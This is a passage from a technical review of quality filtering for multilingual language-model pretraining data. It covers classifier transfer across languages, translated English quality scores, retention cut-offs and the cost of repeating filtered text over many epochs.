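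One such bias is towards factual text. Chen and colleagues report that their classifier performs poorly on narrative and creative writing, because the English raters focus on information. Ali and colleagues note that their method would work with other scales, but they tested only educational value.

### German: separating kinds of quality

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, tested several notions of quality on the German part of FineWeb2. They trained separate classifiers for coherence (rejecting broken and fragmentary text), information value (favouring facts and substance) and educational quality (based on FineWeb-Edu's criteria). They then trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of each selection, repeating the text where necessary. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

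| Training text | Documents kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | – | 34.4 |
| Coherence | 61% | 36.5 |
| Information value | 9% | 38.0 |
| Educational quality | 6% | 38.6 |
| All three combined | 5% | 39.2 |
| Filter based on examples (Messmer and colleagues) | 9% | 37.3 |
| Aleph Alpha's German corpus | 14% | 33.1 |

Coherence alone accounts for 2.1 of the 4.9 points that the combined filter gained, although it removes only two fifths of the documents. This fits the argument by Nait Saada and colleagues that quality filters work largely by removing bad text. But information value and educational quality added more, so the rest of the gain needs another explanation. The difference between the educational filter and the combined one is too small to be meaningful, and about four fifths of the documents that passed the educational filter also passed the other two.

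Each selection had its own tokenizer, which gave the filtered text a slight advantage. The random sample needed 1.49 tokens per word and the combined selection 1.32, so the same number of training tokens covered about 13% more words of the combined selection. This can't explain much of the combined selection's lead, since doubling its training tokens added only 0.9 points. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on the combined selection scored 5.1 points higher than the one trained on the random sample.

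The educational filter also beat the filter based on examples by 1.3 points, with about the same amount of distinct text. Together with the MuRating result, this suggests that grades may work better than examples, but the margin is small and comes from one pair of models. But on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel, the educational filter scored 36.5, below the coherence filter (38.3) and the filter based on examples (40.4). This fits the weakness on narrative text that Chen and colleagues describe.

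The gap was wider after Aynetdinov and colleagues trained the models to follow German instructions. Three large language models judged 1,000 answers from each model and on average marked as correct 14.2% of those for the educational filter, 9.4% for the filter based on examples and 9.1% for the random sample. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference of 5 points, but the judges, like the graders, are language models and may be biased towards the same kind of writing.

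Training a classifier on a language model's grades does not guarantee a good filter. The German company Aleph Alpha used a classifier that sorts pages by features such as grammar and style, and its corpus did worse than the random sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that Aleph Alpha used for grading. Document length is another possible cause, since documents in Aleph Alpha's corpus average 296 tokens, compared with 786 in the random sample.

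Some developers use such grades to select training text for finished models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose German web text includes the top tenth of HPLT, ranked at first by a score based on JQL and in a later phase by a score based on another grader, Propella.

### Portuguese and Hindi

In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B grade 700,000 documents for a Portuguese corpus on a scale of 1 to 5, then trained a small Portuguese classifier on the grades. They also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 46 billion tokens each. A model trained on documents graded 3 or higher scored 32.8% on the harder of ARC's two question sets, compared with 25.6% for one trained on documents graded below 3.

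The difference of 7.2 points overstates the benefit of filtering, because the second model was trained on only the rejected documents, not the whole corpus. Documents graded 3 or higher make up 37% of the Portuguese tokens. If scores rose linearly with the share of these documents, a model trained on unfiltered text would score about 28.3%, and filtering would add 4.5 points.

Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, used the same grader on 320,000 Hindi documents to build LilMoo, a Hindi model with about 0.6 billion parameters. They trained one version on their whole Hindi corpus and another on the documents graded 3 or higher. The second version scored higher overall, 9.9 against 8.7 on a scale where 0 is the baseline for each benchmark. However, about half of the second version's training text was English, and the mixture changed in stages, so the comparison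 doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Fatimah and colleagues leave a comparison of filtering methods, including JQL, to future work.

The two projects also show that the same cut-off can keep very different shares of a corpus. A minimum grade of 3 kept about 9% of the tokens in FineWeb, 37% in the Portuguese corpus and 55% in the Hindi one. The corpora differ, and the Portuguese and Hindi projects both reworded the scale to start at 1, but the choice of grader probably contributed too. A developer who borrows the cut-off without the grader and its instructions could keep six times the intended share of the text.

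## Filtering languages for which there is no training data

JQL, the broadest of the classifiers described so far, was trained on pages in only 35 of the languages in FineWeb2. Most of the other languages have few good examples and no graded pages. A developer can still filter text in these languages if a classifier trained on other languages also works on them.

The encoder might make it possible to filter languages for which there is no training data. XLM-RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words in text from 100 languages, and it tends to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, whatever the language. Turki and colleagues give the example of English "science" and German "Wissenschaft", whose embeddings lie close together. The small network that scores a document takes only the embedding as input. If a Swedish physics lesson and a French one have nearly the same embedding, a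 network trained on Swedish will give them nearly the same score. A fastText classifier can't transfer like this, because it learns separate numbers for each word and has none for most words of a new language.

Transfer can go wrong if the embedding also depends on the language itself. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a part *c*, which reflects the document's content, and a part *l*, which is identical for every document in the language. A linear classifier with weights *w* then computes

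score = *w* · *c* + *w* · *l*.

The second term raises or lowers all of a language's scores equally, so the documents stay in the same order and a percentile cut-off still keeps the right ones. But the classifiers in these studies are not linear. Their hidden layers replace negative values with zero, so a shift in the embedding can also change the order.

Transfer also fails if the encoder was trained on too little text in a language, which probably explains JQL's weaker results in Irish, Maltese and Basque. Nearly all the experiments that included training a language model cover languages that are new to the classifier but familiar to the encoder, which is an easier case than languages new to both.

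### One classifier for many languages

Turki and colleagues trained one pooled classifier on examples from more than 100 languages. To keep large languages from dominating, they used at most 100,000 good examples per language and repeated the examples for small languages up to three times. The examples for some languages are narrow. Those for Asturian, West Frisian and Dagbani all come from a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, which is a doubtful source for Dagbani because its Wikipedia contains English articles.

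They compared the pooled classifier with single-language classifiers by training 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens. The filters kept 10% of the documents, except in Arabic, where they kept 56%. The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Extended" means that the single-language classifier was trained on the same wider range of sources as the pooled one.

| Language | Unfiltered | Own classifier | Own classifier, extended | Pooled classifier |
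|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.3 | 42.4 |
| Spanish | 36.4 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 38.6 |
| French | 39.5 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.6 |
| Arabic | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 37.6 |

The pooled classifier beat the ordinary single-language classifier in three languages and did slightly worse in French, but it also had more sources to learn from. Against single-language classifiers trained on the same sources, it led by an average of only 0.2 points across the four languages, and it had no lead in Chinese. Redrawing a classifier's training examples typically changes one language's score by about 0.6 points, so the four-language average could easily change by 0.3 points, which is more than the pooled classifier's lead.

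The French loss means just as little. It comes from XWinograd, the small pronoun test, where the pooled classifier's model got four fewer questions right. On the other seven benchmarks it averaged 37.8%, compared with 37.4% for the French classifier's model. (The 1.2-point French gain in the paper's abstract comes from a looser filter, which kept 15% of the documents.)

Pooling has neither clearly improved nor clearly harmed filtering in languages that already have their own examples. The lack of clear harm is the more useful result for a developer with a hundred languages to filter, who can train and maintain one classifier instead of a hundred.

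Turki and colleagues also looked at the French pages whose rank changed most. The French classifier gave a score of 0.996 to a page of fluent nonsense about a person who has "a bottle of life", while the pooled classifier gave it 0.02. To test whether this was typical, they had a language model write 10,000 pieces of grammatical nonsense. The pooled classifier was better at rejecting them in French, a little better in Spanish and no better in Chinese.

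### French text chosen by a Nordic classifier

A stricter test leaves the target language out of the classifier's training data. Turki and colleagues trained classifiers on groups of related languages, used them to score French web pages, and compared each ranking with the French classifier's. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation for two sets of training examples, including the core set, which was used for FineWeb2-HQ.

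| Languages in the classifier | Core examples | Extended examples |
|---|---|---|
| Romance, including French | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Romance, without French | – | 0.71 |
| Uralic (Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian) | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Nordic (Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Germanic | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Slavic | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Indo-Aryan (Hindi, Urdu and others) | 0.72 | 0.63 |

A classifier trained on Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, which are unrelated to French, ranked French pages almost exactly as the French classifier did. Turki and colleagues were surprised that the Romance classifier without French did much worse. They suggest that it learned Spanish and Italian sentence patterns that nearly fit French. However, they compare its correlation of 0.71 with the 0.89 of a classifier that used different examples. When both classifiers used the extended examples, leaving out French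 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.71. Even the version that included French agreed less with the French classifier than the Nordic one did, so most of the drop was not caused by leaving out French. Ali and colleagues found the opposite in JQL, where classifiers trained on languages from the same family ranked pages better than those trained on other families.

These correlations measure agreement with the French classifier, which itself makes mistakes. Turki and colleagues therefore trained language models on the French text that two of the classifiers selected. The model trained on the Nordic classifier's selection averaged 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier, 40.6% for the Romance classifier without French, and 39.5% without filtering.

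The Nordic classifier's lead of 0.6 points over the French one is too small to show that it is better. The French score moved by 0.8 points when the researchers redrew that classifier's examples. The Nordic classifier was ahead on four benchmarks and behind on the other four, and its average rank was slightly worse, at 2.25 against 2.12. Most of its lead comes from Include, the collection of local exam questions, where its score corresponds to 190 correct answers out of 419, compared with 174 for the French classifier. Without Include, the lead is 0.2 points.

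Filtering with the Nordic classifier gave a result 2.0 points higher than using unfiltered text, more than twice the shift from redrawing examples. If no French examples had existed, a developer could have used Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ones with no measurable loss. However, the two classifiers needed different cut-offs to keep the top 10% of French pages: 0.027 for the Nordic classifier and 0.045 for the French one.

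### Shared meaning or shared formatting

Turki and colleagues offer two explanations for this transfer. The encoder may represent something like information content or coherence in the same way across languages. Alternatively, the classifier may have learned formatting in its examples that is similar across languages, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles and the templates of instruction datasets.

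They favour the first explanation for the Nordic result, arguing that the classifier cannot rely on surface patterns because these languages share no vocabulary or grammar with French. This argument goes too far, since French and Swedish pages use the same alphabet, digits and punctuation, share many international words, and have similar headings and lists. The researchers accept in their list of limitations that their results do not show which explanation is correct.

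Their counts of training examples give some support to the idea that the classifiers learned formatting. The Aya Collection, the large template-based source, has exactly 3,572,365 examples each for Icelandic, Norwegian, Welsh, Maltese and many other languages, which suggests that it holds the same items translated into each language. It supplies most of the examples for both the Nordic and the French classifiers, so the two probably learned largely from translations of the same texts. They would then agree closely whether they had learned to recognize meaning or layout.

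Individual pages give mixed evidence. The pooled classifier gave 0.999 to a thin French essay on poetry that the French classifier had scored at 0.13. Turki and colleagues attribute the higher score to the essay's labelled introduction, thesis, antithesis and conclusion, which are features of format. The Nordic classifier, however, raised the score of a page about a Paris park that opens with a messy table of opening hours but goes on to cover local history and botany. The researchers picked these extreme cases from hundreds of millions of pages, so the examples show that such changes can happen but don't show how often.

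Which explanation is right matters little for French, since the selected text produced a better model, but it could matter a lot for a rare language. The Romance classifier trained without French moved a psalm from near the bottom of the French ranking to near the top, with a score of 0.994. Many FineWeb2 languages consist mostly of Bible and Wikipedia text. In those languages, a classifier that favours scripture and encyclopedia layouts would select plenty of text and might make a narrow corpus even narrower.

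### English scores for translated pages

Good English classifiers already exist, so another approach is to transfer their judgements. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), from the same research group at EPFL in Lausanne as Turki, do this in three steps:

1. They took a random 0.1% of the pages in FineWeb2's 100 largest languages and had Qwen3-32B translate them into English. The instructions were to preserve style, layout and even typing errors, so that a bad page would remain bad. This produced about 5 million translations and took about 750 hours on H100 chips.
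2. They scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline classifiers.
3. They trained a small network to predict each score from the embedding of the original, untranslated page, and added about a million English pages with their own scores.

The trained network scores a Turkish page directly from its embedding, without translation. The DCLM-Baseline scores are probabilities *p*, so for these the network predicts ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) instead. This spreads out the scores near zero (0.01 becomes −4.6 and 0.001 becomes −6.9), so the network has to learn the difference between them.

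MuRating gave better results when Chen and colleagues rated English pages first and then translated them into other languages, which they attribute to the wider range of topics and styles in English web text. Sabolčec and colleagues instead translated pages into English to rate them, because they wanted the classifier to learn from the pages that people actually publish in each language and because their translation models worked better into English. However, a translator may tidy up clumsy text despite its instructions, which would make the English score too high.

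The experiments used 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens in English and 20 other languages, keeping the top 10% of the text in each language. The number of languages used to train the classifier also varied. Three of the nine benchmarks are only in English, so the last column averages the six that cover several languages.

| Filter | All nine | Six multilingual |
|---|---|---|
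| FineWeb and FineWeb2, no classifier | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| One classifier per language (Messmer and colleagues) | 40.9 | 38.4 |
| Pooled classifier (Turki and colleagues) | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu scores, English pages only | 40.8 | 38.3 |
| the same, with 5 more languages | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| with 10 more | 40.8 | 37.9 |
| with 20 more | 41.4 | 38.5 |
| with 40 more | 41.2 | 38.4 |
| with 100 more | 41.4 | 38.6 |

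Text filtered by any of the classifiers gave clearly better results than unfiltered text, and using translated scores worked about as well as using examples. Using DCLM-Baseline's scores instead of FineWeb-Edu's gave an overall score of 40.9 across all nine benchmarks. Switching the encoder from mmBERT, which supports more than 1,800 language-script pairs, to XLM-RoBERTa lowered the FineWeb-Edu version's score by 0.4 points and raised the DCLM-Baseline version's by 0.6, but these differences look like noise.

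Adding languages to the classifier's training data did not steadily improve results. The classifier with 10 extra languages did worse than the one with 5, and the one with 100 did no better than the one with 20. The classifier in the first FineWeb-Edu row was trained only on English pages, yet using it to filter 20 other languages still raised scores on the multilingual benchmarks by 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 for the version trained on all 100 languages. This is the broadest evidence from trained models that a classifier can work in languages missing from its training data. However, all 20 are among the languages with the most text on the web, and the encoder handles them well.

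### Arabic, Thai and Chinese

JQL's 35 training languages are all spoken in or near Europe. To test transfer to more distant languages, Ali and colleagues applied the trained classifiers unchanged to Arabic, Thai and Chinese. They first translated their graded test pages into the three languages. The classifiers' scores matched the human grades about as well as in the European languages, and in Thai better than the European average, though every page was again a translation from English.

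As in most of the European languages, models trained on text above the 70th percentile beat those trained on text filtered by FineWeb2's rules. The benchmarks were Arabic and Chinese versions of MMLU and reading comprehension tests. In Arabic, the classifiers kept 2% more tokens than the rules, so the gain came from a better choice of pages. In Thai, the classifiers kept 40% fewer tokens, so stricter filtering may explain part of the result.

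### Does transfer import English standards?

A classifier built from English scores might keep pages that would suit an American classroom and discard those about local law, history or customs. To check for this, Sabolčec and colleagues trained separate 1-billion-parameter models for four languages on 30 billion tokens each and tested them on Include, a benchmark of local knowledge. The table gives accuracy in percent.

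| Filter | Chinese | Japanese | French | Portuguese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled classifier | 35.8 | 34.5 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Translated scores, 100 languages | 33.6 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| English pages only | 35.4 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 35.3 |

The averages show no sign of harm. But each language has only about 420 to 550 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 2 points and the differences within each column are mostly noise. The translated scores matched the pooled classifier's, even though the pooled classifier might have had an advantage because Include questions were among its examples of good text.

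The second test used *CulturalBench* (2024), a set of 1,696 questions about everyday culture around the world, each checked by five people. Sabolčec and colleagues used its easier version and tested only models with 8 billion parameters, because the scores of smaller models fluctuated too much. Averaged over all regions, accuracy was 61.4% with the pooled classifier, 61.6% with translated scores and 59.3% with the classifier trained only on English pages.

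The results for single countries are nearly useless because the test seems to have so few questions about each. The scores are consistent with 14 questions about France and 25 about Brazil. On France, the model trained with translated scores got 57.1% and the pooled classifier's model got 64.3%, which would be 8 correct answers against 9. The 2.3-point drop for the English-only classifier rests on many more questions and may be real, but the standard error of a difference between two models would be about 1.7 points if the average weights all 1,696 questions equally and the models' errors are independent.

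The experimental design also made any bias hard to detect. All the 8-billion-parameter models started from the same checkpoint, which had already been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. The filters selected only the last 63 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, and a model is unlikely to lose much cultural knowledge in such a short phase.

Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that the transfer itself adds no regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier and the encoder have none. The larger worry is that one of them does. Both tests compare one filter with another, so they would not reveal a preference that all the filters share. In the 20-language models, average accuracy on Include rose from 28.2% without a classifier to 29.1% with translated scores, which makes a large loss of local knowledge unlikely, although exam questions cover only part of a culture. Chen and colleagues,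 whose raters were also English, suggest developing separate raters for individual languages or selecting text with each culture in mind. None of these studies asked native speakers whether they would have kept the same pages.

### Rare languages: scores without models

Sabolčec and colleagues had too little text to train models for smaller languages and too few benchmarks to test them, so they examined the classifier's scores instead. They had a language model write encyclopedia articles in eight languages ranked between 21st and 100th by size, including Kazakh, Assamese and Basque, and checked whether these articles scored higher than ordinary web pages. The articles covered 19 subjects, with 20 titles per subject.

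The classifier separated the articles from the web pages in every language, even when the language was missing from its training data. Scores in those languages were lower overall, and the separation improved as the researchers added training languages. In MuRating, training on translated pairs brought a classifier's scores for 10,000 translated documents closer together across languages.

Telling an encyclopedia article from a random web page is easy, however. Sabolčec and colleagues' sample article on the octopus has a title and section headings marked with number signs, so a classifier could recognise it by its layout alone. The test also did not depend on the articles being good. A small language model generated the titles, and it wrongly listed Greta Garbo as a philosopher.

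Few models can write languages outside the largest 100, so even machine-written articles were unavailable for these languages. Sabolčec and colleagues had three large models grade web pages on the FineWeb-Edu scale and compared the grades with the classifier's scores. The correlation was positive for every combination of language and model except Asháninka (spoken in Peru) with one model and Hote (spoken in Papua New Guinea) with another.

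This is weak evidence of quality, since a model that can't write a language may not read it well either. Ali and colleagues argue that models understand many languages better than they write them, but their tests covered far larger languages. Even in the published example of a model's grading, which is in Danish, the model gave a 3 to a page about a garden shrub and called it "coherent and well-structured", although the page appears to be a machine translation from English and has a stray code for an English apostrophe in the middle of a sentence. A model that overlooks such faults in Danish is unlikely to notice them in Asháninka. The grading model and the classifier may also agree because both respond to numbers, names and headings, which are recognisable in any language.

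For most rare languages, researchers have checked only the scores and have not trained models on the selected text. Turki and colleagues name Swahili and Urdu as candidates for the next experiments, but both are large compared with most languages in FineWeb2, which have fewer than 10,000 documents each. If a language had 10,000 documents, a filter that keeps 10% would leave 1,000. That is about 700,000 tokens at the average document length that Ali and colleagues report, while the smallest ablation runs described here used 14 billion tokens.

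## How much of the corpus to keep

A classifier only ranks documents, so the developer has to decide where to cut the ranking off. A stricter cut-off raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so the model has to train on the same documents more often.

### Counting the epochs

If a corpus has *D* tokens, the filter keeps a share *r* of them and the model trains on *T* tokens, the number of epochs is about

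*T* / (*rD*).

The table shows this calculation for 119 billion tokens, the main budget that Messmer and colleagues used, assuming that the filter keeps the same share of tokens as of documents.

| Language | Tokens before filtering | Share kept | Tokens left | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 730 billion | 10% | 73 billion | 1.6 |
| Arabic | 127 billion | 56% | 71 billion | 1.7 |
| Arabic | 127 billion | 10% | 13 billion | 9.4 |
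| Danish | 108 billion | 65% | 70 billion | 1.7 |
| Danish | 108 billion | 10% | 11 billion | 11.0 |

With retention rates of 56% for Arabic and 65% for Danish, Messmer and colleagues had enough text for their shorter runs with almost no repetition. Their best classifier tends to select longer documents, so it left somewhat more text than the table shows. At the tested rates, the French, Arabic and Danish models therefore trained for 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 epochs, respectively.

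These figures probably understate the repetition. Messmer and colleagues count 119 billion tokens in their German selection, while Aynetdinov and colleagues count 35 billion in what appear to be the same 43 million documents. The teams used different tokenizers, but that can't explain a more than threefold difference. The larger count probably includes documents repeated through rehydration. If so, a German run of 119 billion tokens goes through the average piece of filtered text about three times, not once. To find the true number of epochs, a developer should therefore take *D* from the deduplicated corpus, before rehydration.

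### What a repeated token is worth

The standard account of repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 English models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, and fitted a formula to the loss on held-out text. If a model goes through *U* distinct tokens once and then repeats them *R* times, the run is worth as much as one pass over

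*D*′ = *U* + *U R*\* (1 − exp(−*R* / *R*\*))

new tokens. The constant *R*\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the fit put it at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Worth this many passes over new text | Value of one more epoch, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 61% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 36% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 7% |

However long training continues, the total never exceeds 16 passes' worth of new text.

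At the retention rates Messmer and colleagues tested on the French, Arabic and Danish corpora, repetition reduces the effective number of training tokens by about 1%. At a retention rate of 10%, training on the 119 billion tokens would be equivalent to training on about 94 billion unrepeated tokens in Arabic and 90 billion in Danish. A filter this strict has to improve the text enough to make up for losing a fifth to a quarter of the effective tokens.

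The loss is much larger in long runs. A run of 4.3 trillion tokens would go through the filtered German text 36 times, which by the formula is equivalent to training on only 1.7 trillion new tokens. The same run on all 973 billion German tokens would take 4.4 epochs and be equivalent to 3.9 trillion new tokens. Filtering would help only if the model learned more than twice as much from a filtered token as from an unfiltered one.

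The evidence is strongest for small numbers of epochs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with only 0.5% higher loss than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also tested 4.2-billion-parameter models on 19 language tasks, and the scores hardly changed up to about four epochs, then fell. Some models trained for 44 epochs became worse partway through, and the formula underestimates their final loss.

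Repeated text is almost as good as new text for up to four epochs. Further repetition can still help, although many developers treat four epochs as a limit. A model with 146 million parameters, trained on just 100 million tokens, reached its lowest loss after about 59 epochs. Filtering OSCAR, an older web corpus, leaves roughly 100 million tokens each in Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. A developer who has plenty of compute but no more text should continue well beyond four epochs.

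### Strict filtering with many epochs

The formula treats all text alike, so it can't show whether ten passes over good text are better than one pass over ordinary text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in English. The filtered corpus was DCLM-Baseline, the top 10% of a larger corpus as selected by a classifier. Ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline produced a better model than one epoch on the larger corpus at several compute budgets.

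This result depended on increasing weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The table shows CORE scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens of filtered text.

| Epochs | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
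| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten epochs. Fang and colleagues suggest multiplying it by roughly the square root of the number of epochs. That would be 3.2 for ten epochs, but doubling worked better than tripling. They also found that repeating filtered text harms a model less when it trains on many tokens per parameter. The small models in the multilingual studies train on about 100 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 here, so repetition should do them fairly little harm.

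German is the only other language in which researchers have tested this so directly. Aynetdinov and colleagues extended their experiment to 200 billion tokens, which meant the model trained on their strictest selection went through its 28 billion tokens 7.2 times. By the formula, this is equivalent to about 169 billion new tokens. The comparison model trained on a random sample of 200 billion tokens without repeating any document, but it did worse on the benchmarks. After both models were trained to follow instructions, judges marked 19.7% of answers as correct for the model trained on the strictest selection and 11.2% for the comparison model.

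Doubling the budget from 100 to 200 billion tokens improved a 1-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points and a 350-million-parameter model by 0.9. With one run of each, this is only weak evidence that larger models gain more, but there is no sign that seven epochs were too many.

Repetition does nothing for a poor selection, such as Aleph Alpha's German corpus, which the model went through 4.8 times.

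### When the rejected text becomes useful

In these experiments, training on the looser corpus never repeated any text. Fang and colleagues expected strict filtering to do worse than looser filtering if there were enough compute to repeat the looser corpus too. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and trained models on either the whole sample or the part that one of five filters kept, for as long as the loss kept improving.

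A model with 15 million parameters still did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 epochs. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model once it had trained for long enough.

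A corpus of 670 million tokens is a realistic size for a smaller language, and a 1-billion-parameter model is well above the size at which unfiltered text gave better results. But the result doesn't transfer directly. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss on English text, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a quality filter can raise benchmark scores without lowering this kind of loss. The strictest filter also left only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, far too few for most purposes.

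The larger the corpus, the more training compute it takes to reach the point where filtering stops helping. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text might give better results than filtered text from about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 119 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. A developer with a large corpus and a small model is therefore far below this point, but one who plans dozens of epochs on a small corpus may have reached it.

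### Tests of different rates

Messmer and colleagues compared keeping 10%, 15% and 20% of the text in Chinese, French and German. The table gives average ranks over both token budgets (lower is better). Unfiltered text had an average rank of 25.54.

| Scorer and example set | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, larger | 11.73 | 12.13 | 15.40 |
| Network, smaller | 16.09 | 15.09 | 15.07 |
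| fastText, larger | 18.61 | 22.05 | 22.52 |
| fastText, smaller | 20.02 | 19.84 | 20.80 |
| Cosine, smaller | 20.67 | 19.02 | 19.24 |
| Cosine, larger | 26.94 | 24.66 | 25.08 |

The strongest classifier ranked best when it kept 10% of the corpus, and the same network trained on the smaller example set ranked best at 20%. But even if all the filters were equally good, the difference between two of these ranks would have a standard deviation of about 2 places. In the first row, 10% leads 15% by 0.4 places, and the ranks in the second row differ by at most one place. There is some evidence that 20% is too much to keep for the classifiers trained on the larger set, but none that 10% is better than 15% for the best of them. The choice of classifier matters more than the choice among these rates.

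Turki and colleagues tested other rates with budgets of 103 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent. In it, "own" means the single-language classifier.

| Language and classifier | 10% | 15% | 20% | 56% | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, pooled | 40.6 | 42.1 | – | – | 39.5 |
| Spanish, pooled | 38.6 | 39.0 | – | – | 36.4 |
| Arabic, own | 36.6 | – | 36.5 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
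| Arabic, pooled | 37.0 | – | 37.1 | 37.6 | 37.1 |

They conclude that 10% may be too strict for French. The gain of 1.5 points is larger than the usual shift from redrawing a classifier's examples, but three quarters of it comes from two small tests. On Include, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 47.3%, or about 21 more correct answers out of 419. On XWinograd, the gain was three correct answers. The average gain over the other six benchmarks was 0.5 points, close to the Spanish gain of 0.4, and both could be noise. On this evidence, a developer could reasonably choose 15% over 10%, since it keeps 50% more text without lowering accuracy.

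For Arabic, Turki and colleagues made ten copies of the 10% selection and five of the 20% selection. A training run of 103 billion tokens would use about eight and four of those copies, respectively. With either classifier, models trained on these two selections scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than models trained on the 56% selection.

Repetition may not be the main cause. By the formula, eight epochs reduce the value of the budget by 18% and four epochs by only 7%, so the 20% selection should have done better than the 10% selection, but the two scored almost the same. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers are not very good at finding better Arabic text. Even at 56%, the Arabic-only classifier did no better than no filter, and if a classifier ranks text poorly, a stricter cut-off discards more text with little gain in quality. This would also explain why ten epochs worked in English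 and about eight did not in Arabic.

The JQL experiments by Ali and colleagues show that a better ranking can improve quality without reducing the amount of text, which matters most for languages with little text. The looser cut-off produced a gain of 4.6% while keeping 4.8% more tokens than FineWeb2's rules, and over 9% more in Spanish. The stricter one produced a gain of 7.2% while keeping 15.8% fewer tokens than those rules. They tested nothing stricter, so the experiments don't show where the gains would end.

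### Why the percentages don't match

JQL seems to work best when it keeps 30% of the documents, and the other classifiers when they keep 10% or 15%, but these percentages are not directly comparable because the starting corpora differ. Ali and colleagues start from deduplicated text that has not been filtered with FineWeb2's rules. Messmer and Turki start from FineWeb2, after those rules have already removed a large share of the text.

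The two JQL filters keep the equivalent of about 105% and 84% of FineWeb2's tokens. Both are much looser than any filter Messmer and colleagues tried in French, German or Chinese. The results are compatible, since the JQL experiments show gains from moderate filtering and the other experiments show gains from much stricter filtering. The nominal 30% is a maximum, because a page must pass the cut-off with three classifiers.

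The share of English text kept can also be misleading when it describes only one filtering step. DCLM-Baseline keeps 10% of the documents that pass its rule-based filters, but when Mohri and colleagues ran the full pipeline on raw crawled text, 2.1% of the tokens remained.

Keeping the same share of documents can leave different shares of tokens, because some classifiers rank short documents higher and others rank long ones higher. In French, keeping 10% of documents left between 6% and 18% of the tokens, depending on the classifier. Part of any difference in results between two classifiers may therefore come from corpus size, since one corpus can be up to three times as large as the other. Researchers could avoid this by taking the top-ranked documents from each classifier until they reach a set number of tokens.

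The released FineWeb2-HQ keeps 10% even in Arabic and Danish, where Messmer and colleagues tested only the looser rates. In the closest test of a 10% Arabic selection, by Turki and colleagues, filtering with the Arabic-only classifier, built by the same recipe, scored half a point below no filtering. The release is better suited to models that cover many languages, because each language then has a smaller token budget. If 21 languages share 100 billion tokens equally, Danish gets less than 5 billion, and the model need not repeat any Danish text. For a Danish-only model, a developer can use the published embeddings to rescore all the documents and choose a looser cut-off.

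### Alternatives to a single cut-off

A cut-off treats every document kept as equally useful. Fang and colleagues instead used each document's rank to set its number of copies in the training data, so that the best appear several times and the worst not at all. They ranked documents separately by classifier score and by number of copies in the crawl, then used the lower of the two positions. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens.

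With a pool of 3.8 trillion tokens, taking one copy of each top-ranked document gave a CORE score of 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a random selection. A graded scheme, which used up to four copies of each document with the number falling steadily with rank, scored 46.0, while four copies of every selected document scored 44.6. With a pool of only 280 billion tokens, the graded scheme did best. Most languages other than English are closer to this second case, but none of the multilingual studies described here tried the graded scheme with a classifier's scores.

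Adding unfiltered text back has been less successful. Messmer and colleagues replaced 5% or 10% of their filtered text with unfiltered FineWeb2, and the average rank for their best classifier stayed between 5.1 and 5.4. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained a German model on 50 billion random tokens, then 50 billion strictly filtered ones. It scored 37.6%, while a model trained only on filtered text scored 39.2%.

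### Choosing a rate

The evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

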